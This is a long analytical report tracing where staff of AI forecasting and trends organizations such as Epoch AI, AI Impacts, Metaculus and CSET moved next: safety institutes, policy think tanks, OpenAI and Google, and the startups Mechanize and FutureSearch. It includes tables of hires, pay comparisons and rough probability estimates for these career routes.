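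Heim's own account suggests that his research at RAND relied heavily on trends work. He told RAND that when he sees a trend growing exponentially, "that's when it's time to alert policymakers," and that he and his colleagues had estimated exponential growth in AI compute. He also explained that export controls on chips depend on the assumptions that AI will keep needing compute and that the hardware will keep improving. He saw his job as collecting data to keep his forecasts on such points up to date.

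But he could have used Epoch AI's numbers without working there. Epoch AI had publicly released its dataset on the training compute of more than 100 models, so a GovAI researcher could have downloaded it. Helping to produce the estimates no doubt taught him more than downloading them would have, but the trends work probably influenced what he did at RAND more than whether RAND hired him.

RAND later took an interest in his forecasting and interviewed him to guide how it recruits and trains forecasters. It published the interview in December 2024, eleven months after he started. RAND runs the platform he forecast on, so it also had a reason to present him as a success.

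Sanders's career is better evidence that trends work helps people get policy jobs. Nothing CNAS has published about him mentions an earlier policy job or policy degree. His trading experience and mathematics degree could explain the "quantitative analysis" on their own, but many people have both, and his work at Epoch AI is what connects his background to chips and AI. But CNAS filled the other four jobs in the table with people whose biographies show no work for a trends organization. Three of those four have also worked on compute policy: Egan and Withers at CNAS, and Epstein before he joined. Trends work seems to be one way into that kind of job, and a government career leads to a higher rank.

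For Rahman, the question is mainly about skills. He may have learned data science at Harvard, but MIRI's biography of him stresses his knowledge of AI models and clusters, much of which he built up at Epoch AI. Contacts may also have helped. Issa Rice's AI Watch lists people from AI Impacts who also held positions at MIRI, so trends researchers and MIRI staff had been mixing for years.

Cambeiro's degree was in biology, and he had worked in a molecular biology lab since 2017, three years before he started at Metaculus. His forecasting prizes then set him apart from other biology graduates. The two employers were also linked, because Metaculus developed a biosecurity forecasting tournament with IFP and the nonprofit Guarding Against Pandemics, which put up $25,000 in prizes. IFP would have had reason to know about Cambeiro, who oversaw biosecurity forecasts at Metaculus.

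People have moved in the other direction too. Cottier, who was still at Epoch AI in March 2026, had previously been a research fellow on the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities. That team worked closely with Epoch AI in its early days, when Rethink Priorities was Epoch AI's fiscal sponsor. Tom Davidson, who was at Open Philanthropy when he advised Epoch AI in 2022, has since written several papers with Hadshar for Forethought. When a few organizations share staff, advisers and funders, people can move between them mainly because of those ties rather than their work.

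## Moves into government

None of Epoch AI's seven founders was in government in late 2026. A search of the people AISI and CAISI have named since 2023 found no one who came straight from a trends organization or forecasting platform. But both institutes have named only a small share of their staff, mostly leaders.

### Where the named staff came from

AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth arrived that June, and only one was a frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience. Hogarth measured progress by adding up the team's years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 50 after 11 weeks and 150 by the end of October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

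The taskforce said its first researchers had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind and three AI safety groups (the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research), but didn't name them. The table covers 13 people at AISI or its taskforce whose names and backgrounds are public, and four senior appointments on the US side. It lists each person by their last main job before joining.

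| Last main job | AISI and its taskforce | CAISI and its predecessor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Yarin Gal, Chris Summerfield (Oxford); David Krueger (Cambridge); Nitarshan Rajkumar (doctoral student); Xander Davies (Harvard) | Arvind Raman (Purdue) | 6 |
| Civil service or government adviser | Ollie Ilott, Nate Burnikell, Henry de Zoete | None | 3 |
| Frontier lab | Jade Leung (OpenAI), Geoffrey Irving (Google DeepMind) | Collin Burns (Anthropic) | 3 |
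| Other nonprofit | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) | Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center), Chris Fall (MITRE) | 3 |
| Intelligence agency | Adam Beaumont (GCHQ) | None | 1 |
| Business | Ian Hogarth | None | 1 |
| Trends organization or forecasting platform | None | None | 0 |

Frontier labs supplied fewer of these people than the AI Security Institute (AISI) implies in its publicity. When AISI had just over 30 technical staff, it said they included "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford." Its home page used the same words in October 2026, when it had more than 100. Among the people AISI has named, Leung, Irving, Gal and Summerfield fit the description.

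Some of the 17 moved only briefly or partially. Burns left CAISI within days, and Krueger returned to academia after helping for six months. The taskforce announced in October 2023 that Chowdhury would join, but by February 2024 she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). Gal held his role jointly with his post at Oxford.

Counting every past employer would change the rows a little. It would add Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI, to the people from frontier labs. According to the government biography *Ollie Ilott*, Ilott was a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank, before he joined the civil service, and he worked in the prime minister's office before becoming AISI's founding director. His move from a think tank into government came several years before AISI existed, and he had no known work on AI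 trends.

No rule puts anyone in the bottom row. The count also covers only two institutes, so it can't show whether anyone has moved from a trends organization to the EU AI Office or a ministry.

### How much the missing names matter

AISI has over 100 technical staff, but the AI Safety Institute's *AISI Team* page listed only six people in March 2025, all of them leaders. That December, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) credited 66 contributors, without their earlier employers. Five of the 66 are in the table above. The 66 include none of the 14 people on the 2022 rosters of Epoch AI and AI Impacts, nor Sanders, Rahman or Cambeiro, who went to policy organizations.

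The other 61 contributors may include former staff of trends organizations who joined later or who never appeared on a public list. Individual biographies often don't show whether someone worked at one. *Jacob Merizian*, a biography from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes an AISI team lead's past research, including work on computing hardware as a means of governing AI, but doesn't say where he did it. In the US, NIST's *Jodi Casabianca* (2026) gives a CAISI scientist's title and team but nothing about her career.

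Leaders are also a poor group to examine, because Epoch AI launched in 2022 and nobody could have had much more than a year's experience there in 2023. AISI might have hired someone with that experience as a researcher, but it is unlikely to have made them a research director and announced it.

Suppose that two of 100 technical staff at AISI had come from Epoch AI. A random 13 of those 100 would include neither of them about three times in four, yet two people would be equal to almost a tenth of Epoch AI's own staff of 21. A route can therefore be common among people who leave a small organization but account for very few of the employer's staff. The empty row in the table is good evidence that trends organizations are not a main source of AISI's leaders, but weak evidence about an Epoch AI researcher's chances of getting a job there.

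### Why there may be few such hires

Hogarth's measure of success favored people who had spent years building or studying AI models. A year or two at a trends organization would have added little to the total, if the taskforce had counted it at all.

AISI can also get trends work without hiring trends staff. It paid for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, which explored why researchers' predictions about this automation differ and how they would test for the relevant capabilities. AISI also does some trend analysis itself. In its 2025 report, it used a method from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It cited Epoch AI for the growth of training compute.

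Researchers could also work with the government from outside, through partnerships. In October 2023 the taskforce took on Apollo Research, which Epoch AI co-founder Marius Hobbhahn had started that year, to help it understand how people might lose control of AI systems. A count of government employees would not include Hobbhahn, although the organization he led was working for the government.

Pay is a less likely obstacle. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that staff below the senior leaders at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can earn up to £145,000, about $195,000, and that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. AISI's job advertisement *Research Director* (August 2025) offered £105,000 to £145,000. That would be a large pay cut for someone from OpenAI but probably a raise for someone from Epoch AI,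 which offered $60,000 to $80,000 in 2022, although its salaries may have gone up since.

The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas. Davies, an American, leads one of its red teams, which attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Applicants for policy and operations roles need Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or some other qualifying tie to the UK. Some jobs also require security vetting, for which applicants must usually have lived in the UK for at least two years, or ten for the highest level. So an American data analyst at Epoch AI could apply for a job testing models, but probably not for a policy job.

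### Paul Christiano

Christiano looks like the strongest case of someone moving from a trends organization into government. The entry *AI Impacts* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists him and Katja Grace as the organization's founders in 2014. In 2024 he joined the leadership team of the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, as head of AI safety, according to *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024).

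AI Impacts only partly confirms the first step. The AI Impacts page *Katja Grace* calls Grace the organization's "co-founder" but doesn't name who founded it with her. The EA Forum cites 2014 and 2015 newsletters from MIRI, the nonprofit that Rahman later joined. Rice's AI Watch also lists AI Impacts among Christiano's ten organizations, without dates.

Whatever Paul Christiano did for AI Impacts was probably not his main job. The title of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy, *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), shows that he was a doctoral student at Berkeley in May 2015, months after AI Impacts began.

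He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, which worked on making the models behave as intended, and then co-founded and ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The EA Forum page *Paul Christiano* also lists him as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, a board member of the research nonprofit Ought and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. In September 2023 he joined the advisory board of the British taskforce, his first known government role.

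Christiano's work at ARC explains his appointment to the US institute far better than his connection to AI Impacts does. ARC's evaluations team, ARC Evals, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could copy themselves and acquire resources before the companies released them. The British taskforce had made ARC Evals one of its first partners. The US institute also set out to test models before release, so by 2024 Christiano had experience very close to the job.

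Christiano's career doesn't count as an indirect move, because he seems never to have had a main job at a trends organization. If better records showed that AI Impacts was his main employer for a time, it would count as one, with at least two employers in between. Even then, it would be hard to credit AI Impacts with his appointment, since he had already led a team at one of the world's best-known AI companies.

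### CSET staff in Washington

More people are known to have moved into the US government from CSET than from any other trends organization. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and became head of RAND the following year. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow, became senior director for technology at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, who led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, joined the White House and became its special adviser on AI. Saif Khan, a research fellow who had written about semiconductors, worked at the National Security Council and then the Commerce Department.

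None of the four came from CSET's data team. Matheny was the director and the others were policy analysts, so their moves don't show that building datasets leads to government jobs. Four cases are also too few to show that data staff are less likely to move into government. If the data team had made up a quarter of CSET's staff in 2021, roughly its share in 2026, and everyone had been equally likely to leave for government, there would have been about a 32% chance that none of four leavers came from the data team.

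Matheny and Chhabra were both returning to government after a period at CSET, and their earlier government work probably mattered more than anything they did there. Matheny had directed IARPA, the intelligence research agency, and Chhabra had served at the National Security Council.

Rice's AI Watch table of people with several positions leaves out all four. It lists seven people with a post at CSET, and their other organizations are places such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The table doesn't record government posts, so anyone using it would conclude that CSET mostly exchanges staff with AI companies and Oxford.

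People in White House policy jobs rarely outlast the president who appointed them, but taking such a job still counts as a change of main employer, unlike a secondment, in which a person works elsewhere temporarily while remaining employed by their own organization. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets university staff work for a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. Georgetown employs CSET's researchers, so CSET's data team can use this route. If a biography has only "served at the Department of Commerce", readers can't tell whether the person was seconded or took a job there.

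The British taskforce used secondments from the start. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment in 2023 to design tests of AI's effects on society, so the table of recruits doesn't include them. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to exchange expert staff. The two governments promised such exchanges again in 2025, according to *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* from Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy.

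### Nitarshan Rajkumar

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, recruited Rajkumar to DSIT, and he paused his PhD to join in April 2023. In June, he was the only frontier AI researcher Hogarth found there. By July the two were hiring the taskforce's first staff. One potential recruit told them they might never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who joined seven months later.

Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reports that he advised the technology department and its predecessor for two years, longer than Hogarth's account implies. He may have done some advisory work before joining DSIT. He said on X that he would keep working on "advancing global progress in AI."

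By March 2026, Epoch AI was listing him as its partnership adviser, alongside its other outside advisers and separately from its staff, so this was not a change of main employer either. Epoch AI doesn't say what he does in the role or when he started. His knowledge of how British officials commission research could be useful to Epoch AI, which has sold them its analysis.

Epoch AI has received AISI money and help from one of AISI's founders. No one is publicly known to have moved from Epoch AI's staff to AISI's.

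### How the openings changed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now (2025), a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, took this as a sign that the government was turning its attention to AI in defense and national security.

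Ilott moved to a more senior job at DSIT in August 2025. Beaumont, who had been in government since 2007 and was formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as AISI's interim director that autumn. The next director, De Zoete, was a longtime government adviser on AI who had also founded a startup. All three directors have therefore come from inside government, while people from labs and universities have run the research.

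Andy Burnham became prime minister on July 20, 2026 and abolished DSIT, AISI's parent department, the same day. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganizations. Industry estimates put the time lost at up to six months.

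Most of the well-known researchers left their posts in 2026, but the reorganization doesn't explain all the departures. Irving announced he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit. Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. By November Gal was no longer a research director either. Of the four people who fit AISI's statement about senior alumni, only Summerfield may still have been in his old job.

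People already in government took some of the posts. Burnikell, a civil servant who had been the taskforce's head of safety in 2023, became chief strategy officer in August, when de Zoete became director. Ilott went to lead a new AI Taskforce at the center of government, separate from the 2023 one, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Outsiders saw conflicting signals about moving into government. Irving, who was looking for a successor, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that it was "an especially good time" for many technical specialists in AI governance to work for a government. He admitted that he had been wrong to think, when he left DeepMind, that most useful safety research had to happen inside AI companies. AISI was still advertising for research staff after it moved to the Cabinet Office, including a *Misuse Red Team* vacancy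 that closed on September 30. By November, its careers page listed no technical vacancies and only one other job, for a workplace technology engineer. This could be a pause between hiring rounds or the start of a longer freeze.

The American institute has been less stable than AISI and has much less money. It received about $10 million in 2026, while AISI receives £66 million a year, roughly nine times as much. In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed it from the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called CAISI's remit pro-innovation and pro-science.

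In April 2026 the department picked Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that officials chose Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the *Washington Post*, attributes Burns's removal to the White House realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His frontier lab background seems to have lost him the job, although similar backgrounds helped people get senior jobs in London.

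Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on July 20. Raman took over temporarily, three weeks after becoming director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Raman was still CAISI's acting director in early September, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026).

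CAISI's influence was also uncertain. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI was not among the participants when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities found with AI. CAISI's published tests of Chinese models are closer to what trends organizations do, because they compare models from different developers. Someone from Epoch AI would have relevant experience for that work, but they would be applying to a small office with an acting head, where the last director from outside government and its contractors had lasted less than a week.

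## Moves into AI companies and startups

Among people whose names are public, more have moved from trends organizations and forecasting platforms to AI companies and startups than to the safety institutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, once a researcher at AI Impacts, joined OpenAI's governance staff. Three researchers left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which makes training tasks for AI that writes software. Seven people who had worked at Metaculus founded or joined FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters. Ten of these 11 people moved in two groups, so there were far fewer than 11 separate decisions.

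### Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI

Kokotajlo gave up a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts. He then went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes AI could bring, and from there to OpenAI, according to the career summary on his online profile.

He worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022, and the company asked him to forecast how fast AI would progress. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers on much the same question. Of the known moves, his is the clearest sign that the policy side of a frontier lab has wanted forecasting for its own sake. It is weaker evidence that his time at AI Impacts led to the job. OpenAI hired him from the Center on Long-Term Risk, and his summary has no dates, so he may have spent only a short time at AI Impacts.

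The forecasting seems to have contributed to his departure. He told The New York Times in 2024 that the work had convinced him the industry would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, by 2027. He put the chance that AI would catastrophically harm humanity at around 70%, and thought OpenAI's leaders were too excited by the possibilities to take the risks seriously enough. He resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and gave his reason as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI."

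Four months after resigning, he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company remained. He didn't think they had coordinated, and described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up." These figures are his own estimates, but OpenAI did dissolve its AGI Readiness team later that year. Soon afterward, a policy researcher who had spent almost three and a half years at OpenAI, working on tests for dangerous capabilities and on how to govern AI agents, left believing that the same goals were easier to pursue from outside.

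Kokotajlo is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, according to Lawfare. The nonprofit is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes how AI might come to far exceed human abilities. A follow-up of his career in late 2026 would therefore show him back at an organization whose main product is forecasts, and would omit his roughly two years at OpenAI.

### Joint roles at CSET and the AI Index

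CSET and the Stanford AI Index both have close ties to frontier labs, but the best-known examples are people who held roles at both at once rather than moving from one to the other. Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 while working at CSET. Jack Clark was already working on policy at OpenAI when he sat on the AI Index's steering committee, so the index did not bring him to a lab. He later co-founded Anthropic.

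The links between CSET and the labs in Issa Rice's AI Watch don't show that people left CSET for a lab, because they could be board seats, advisory posts or changes of employer in either direction. Junior moves would be even harder to spot. Think tanks announce new research associates because their reputations depend on their analysts, but labs have less reason to announce junior members of their policy teams.

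### From Epoch AI to Mechanize and Google

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize on April 17, 2025. All three moved there directly from Epoch AI. Before Epoch, Barnett was a data scientist at Metaculus, according to the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle. Besiroglu had also worked at Metaculus.

In their launch text for Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would allow AI to automate the whole economy. They expected most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary jobs, and less from "geniuses in a data center," a phrase associated with the leaders of the big labs. They measured the potential market by wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Besiroglu told The Decoder (*Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*) that "our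 goal is to fully automate work." The first target was software development.

Mechanize sells training tasks, called environments, to the leading AI labs and doesn't train models itself. Each task consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader that decides whether the AI did the job, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). The AI might have to add a feature or find a bug. After it changes the code, the grader scores the result, and the lab uses the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring behavior more likely. One engineer takes about a week to build a task, and most of that time goes into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat.

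This is close to building a benchmark at Epoch AI, which also requires realistic tasks, a clear definition of success and protection against cheating. But Epoch AI publishes a model's score to show how capable the model is, while a lab using a Mechanize task uses the score to train the model. The same task can't do both jobs well, because a model trained on a test will score higher on it without necessarily being better at anything else. The founders could take their skills with them, but training models on Epoch AI's benchmarks would have made those benchmarks unreliable as measurements.

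In April 2026 Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*. By August, Google was in talks over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 staff and take a non-exclusive license to its technology. The Next Web explains that this figure is the value of the whole deal, so it is not the price of the company or the pay of the people who moved.

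Google completed the deal by September 12, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Business Insider. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, according to his LinkedIn profile, and more than ten of Mechanize's engineers reportedly also went there. They work mainly on mid-training, a stage between a model's first training on large amounts of text and its final tuning. Mechanize has a new chief executive and was expected to keep running its other business without its founding team. Barnett and Erdil count as not traced because the report doesn't name their next employers.

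Besiroglu's job moves him from the startup category to the frontier lab category in the count of Epoch AI's seven founders. By the autumn of 2026, he was the only founder at a frontier lab, and Marius Hobbhahn was the only one at a startup. The 95% interval for the share of founders at a frontier lab is now 0.4% to 58%.

Besiroglu reached Google through a company that sold to AI labs, and nothing suggests that he went there to work on policy. Google's coding models had fallen behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it wanted people who could find where such models fail and write fair tests for those failures. Many people at Epoch AI have similar skills, but few would want to take the same path, because it meant founding a company and finding customers.

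### From Metaculus to FutureSearch

Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips founded FutureSearch in August 2023 to build an AI that could predict the future. In June 2026 the company's website listed 12 people, seven of whom, including both founders, had worked at Metaculus.

| Person | Job at Metaculus | Job at FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Schwarz | Chief technology officer | Chief executive |
| Lawrence Phillips | Head of the AI team | Chief technology officer |
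| Peter Mühlbacher | Research scientist | Founding research scientist |
| Daniel Hnyk | Director of engineering | Vice president, engineering |
| Tom Liptay | Director of forecasting | Director of forecasting |
| Jack Wildman | Senior software engineer | Senior software engineer |
| Nikos Bosse | Research strategy | Research engineer |

Most of them do nearly the same job for a different employer. Following up only the forecasters and researchers on a roster would miss Wildman and Hnyk, who are engineers. Bosse is a less certain case because Metaculus may not have been his main employer. He was earning a medical degree and a PhD while he worked on strategy there.

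The other five listed staff had never worked at Metaculus, but three of them had worked somewhere one of the founders had. McKenna Meyer managed Google's internal prediction market, which Schwarz had created, and two research scientists came from the drug company GSK, where Phillips had once worked. So eight of the ten people who weren't founders shared a former employer with a founder, though they didn't necessarily overlap there. This suggests that knowing the founders helped at least as much as having worked for a forecasting platform.

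The list also cannot show how likely someone leaving Metaculus was to end up at a startup, because it leaves out everyone who went elsewhere.

FutureSearch did well early. In 2024 its AI bet on a prediction market without human help and beat the median human, and the company worked out where OpenAI's revenue came from. It raised its seed round that November and has sold research on the business and future of AI to all of the top AI companies. It has also published two tests for AI, one of research skills and one of forecasting. By 2026 much of its work resembled Epoch AI's, which includes estimating AI companies' revenue and doing commissioned research for them. FutureSearch opened its platform to the public early that year. In June it was advertising only a general application, with no specific jobs, so it probably wasn't growing quickly.

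Ten people moved to the two startups from Epoch AI or Metaculus, and nine of them, including Barnett and Besiroglu, had worked at Metaculus at some point. The tenth, Erdil, has no Metaculus job on the public lists.

### The dispute over Mechanize

Mechanize's launch upset some people in the effective altruism movement, where Epoch AI had looked for donors and job applicants. They thought of Epoch AI as a safety organization, and three of its staff had left to speed up AI development. Some asked whether Mechanize would build on benchmarks made at Epoch AI, and whether it would pay for them.

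A more careful version of the complaint concerned donors. In February 2023 Epoch AI was raising money to last until September 2025. If its staff had become less worried about AI in the meantime, it might have spent donations on work the donors would no longer have funded, and might owe them the unspent part. The person who raised this accepted that nobody outside Epoch AI knew what it had promised, and that donors had arguably received the data they paid for.

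The founders argued that automation would benefit nearly everyone. Barnett and colleagues wrote that automating all labor could produce "vast abundance, much higher standards of living, and new goods and services," and that they wanted this as soon as possible. Barnett described the company as a bet on broad automation. The founders' defenders said the three had long doubted the usual arguments about AI takeover and had said so on podcasts, so listeners should not have felt deceived.

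An investor in Mechanize, who disclosed the stake, worried less about AI that does ordinary jobs than about the labs' plans for a data center full of geniuses. One critic replied that training environments are useful for both. The critic's argument was stronger, because Mechanize's customers are the leading labs and its first product teaches models to write software, which is most of what a lab would need to automate to speed up its own research.

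Others saw no reason to be upset, because ambitious AI startups usually fail and this one was unlikely to change how fast AI progressed. Sixteen months after the launch, however, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to get the team's help with its models. This doesn't show how much Mechanize accelerated AI, if at all, but it makes the company much harder to dismiss as too small to matter.

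People can reasonably disagree about whether Epoch AI was ever a safety organization. In its 2022 announcement, Epoch AI said that its mission was to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that it wanted to inform grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. It did not commit to slowing AI down or making it safe. But it named Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities as close collaborators, and to explain why its questions mattered it cited an argument that the speed of AI progress is highly relevant to alignment research, the attempt to make AI behave as people intend. A reader could reasonably have seen it as part of the safety movement, even if a new employee reasonably thought of the job as measurement.

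Epoch AI reposted the launch announcement and wished the founders luck, which some critics took as an endorsement. Jaime Sevilla, who was staying on as director, said he had started the organization to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He favored faster development on balance, so that people would benefit sooner, and worried more about concentration of power and a gradual loss of human influence than about a violent takeover. He stressed that these views were his own, and that disagreement among Epoch's staff helped them work out what would happen.

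The last point is the strongest reason to reject some critics' proposal to hire only people who share a view of AI risk. An organization that estimates how quickly AI is improving has to be willing to publish estimates its supporters don't like. If everyone on the staff wanted the same policy, outsiders would have good reason to suspect the estimates, and staff might check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. The drawback is that a funder who cares about safety will sometimes pay to train people who then work against the funder's goals.

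Sevilla also pointed out that two well-known warnings about AI rely heavily on Epoch AI's work, although he disagrees with both. They are *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, which came out on April 3, 2025, with a timeline forecast that FutureSearch had helped to write. Mechanize launched two weeks later. People from AI Impacts, Metaculus and Epoch AI had worked on similar questions with some of the same data but had drawn opposite conclusions about what to do.

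Mechanize, a startup founded by three trends researchers, counts as a successful move in a tally of destinations. A donor who had supported Epoch AI for safety reasons could see the same move as a loss. Someone's previous employer shows what they have worked on, but is a poor guide to what they want to happen.

### How much the jobs pay

Pay is one plausible reason people leave trends organizations for companies and seldom go the other way. Almost any other employer that needed the same skills would have paid more than the salaries Epoch AI advertised in 2022.

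| Employer | Documented pay | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | $60,000 to $80,000 | All advertised research and management jobs |
| AISI, 2025 | £105,000 to £145,000 (about $141,000 to $195,000) | Research directors |
| Frontier labs, 2026 | Multimillion-dollar packages | Technical researchers who turned them down to work at AISI |

The lowest salary in AISI's range is about 1.8 times the highest in Epoch AI's, but the two aren't equivalent. A research director at AISI is more senior than most of the people Epoch AI was hiring, and three years of inflation separate the offers. Epoch AI may also pay much better now. It spent about $238,000 per full-time employee in 2025. That covers all its costs, including offices, computing and outside contributors, so average pay must be lower, but it leaves room for salaries well above $80,000.

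Frontier labs offer much higher pay to the most sought-after researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, compared their salaries to those of professional athletes and said that shares can make early employees billionaires. A policy analyst who moved from CSET to a lab would be unlikely to get anything close, and these offers are a poor guide to what Kokotajlo earned in OpenAI's governance division.

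Founding a startup has the widest range of outcomes. Suppose someone leaves a senior job at Epoch AI on the 2022 salary scale and ends up with 5% of a company like Mechanize. At a valuation of $500 million, that stake is worth $25 million on paper, or more than 300 years of their old salary. Most startups never reach such a valuation, and many founders end up with nothing.

Pay doesn't explain all of the moves. Sevilla has said that he stayed at Epoch AI despite chances to join major AI labs because he thought its work had more impact and did more good. Kokotajlo left a lab for a nonprofit. James Sanders, Pablo Villalobos and Robi Rahman left Epoch AI for CNAS, GovAI and MIRI, none of which can offer shares. For people like them, moving between nonprofits would be financially easy, and the type of work or its influence could decide where they go.

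The difference in pay probably matters more for the trends organizations, because they and the startups that supply AI labs now need the same people. Anyone who can build Epoch AI's cybersecurity benchmarks could also build training environments, and a startup selling those environments to the labs could offer equity as well as a salary.

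## How hard it is to get in, and what fellowship records show

Most applicants to trends organizations don't get a job there. AI Impacts hired five people from more than 250 applicants in 2022, or under 2%. Stewart and Grace don't break down the applicants by job, but one of the five hires ran operations, so applicants for research jobs were competing for four places.

### The odds at other organizations

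Epoch AI, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute don't appear to have published comparable figures, but Epoch AI's published hiring plans give a rough idea of its number of openings. In 2022 it planned to fill two to four full-time jobs over the summer. Its *2023 Impact Report* names two new staff, David Owen and Robi Rahman, and sets a target of two to four more for 2024, which would have brought the total to between 14 and 16.

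Epoch AI had 21 full-time staff at the end of 2025, even though three researchers had left that spring to found Mechanize. If it met its 2024 target, it must have hired at least eight people in 2025. That is a lot for an organization of its size, but very few compared with the number of people who would like to work there.

Applying also takes time. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* describes screening questions that take from 20 minutes to a few hours, then an interview and a second screening. Forecasting Research Institute's *Research Assistant*, a job advertisement, describes a paid ten-hour work test and a 45-minute interview. The job's pay started at $20 an hour, or about $41,600 for a year of 40-hour weeks.

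The 2% figure is four years old, and competition for this kind of work has grown since. GovAI received 9,700 applications for its fellowships in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. Some of the growth probably comes from applicants with little chance of getting in. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* reports that a survey of 91 organizations about its job board found it was sending employers more low-quality candidates than in 2024. Raw applicant counts therefore make the odds look worse than they are for a strong candidate.

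### Multiplying the two chances

An applicant's chance of reaching one of the four destinations through a trends organization is the chance of getting a job there, *h*, multiplied by the chance that someone who gets that job later moves to one of those destinations, *m*.

chance of completing the route = *h* × *m*

AI Impacts' hiring gives an *h* of 2%. The best available figure for *m* is 43%, because three of Epoch AI's seven founders are now at a policy group, a frontier lab or a startup. Multiplying the two gives about 0.9%, or one applicant in 117.

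This calculation assumes that ordinary employees move on as often as founders, that the two organizations are alike, that the 2022 odds of getting in still hold and that the applicant is average. The first assumption is the weakest, since founders never had to apply. Even if all four are right, *m* could be anywhere from 10% to 82% because it is based on only seven people, which puts the result between 0.2% and 1.6%. For a government job alone, the estimate is zero and the upper limit about 0.8%.

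A strong applicant has much better odds. If only 50 of the 250 applicants were serious contenders, each of them would have had a 10% chance of a job and about a 4% chance of completing the route. Applying widely also helps. Ten applications with a 2% chance each would produce at least one offer 18% of the time if the decisions were independent, but employers tend to reject the same people for the same reasons, so the true figure is lower.

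These numbers don't measure a person's chance of ever working in AI policy. Someone AI Impacts turned down could still join a think tank another way, and most of the AI analysts at CNAS got there by other routes.

### What three fellowships have published

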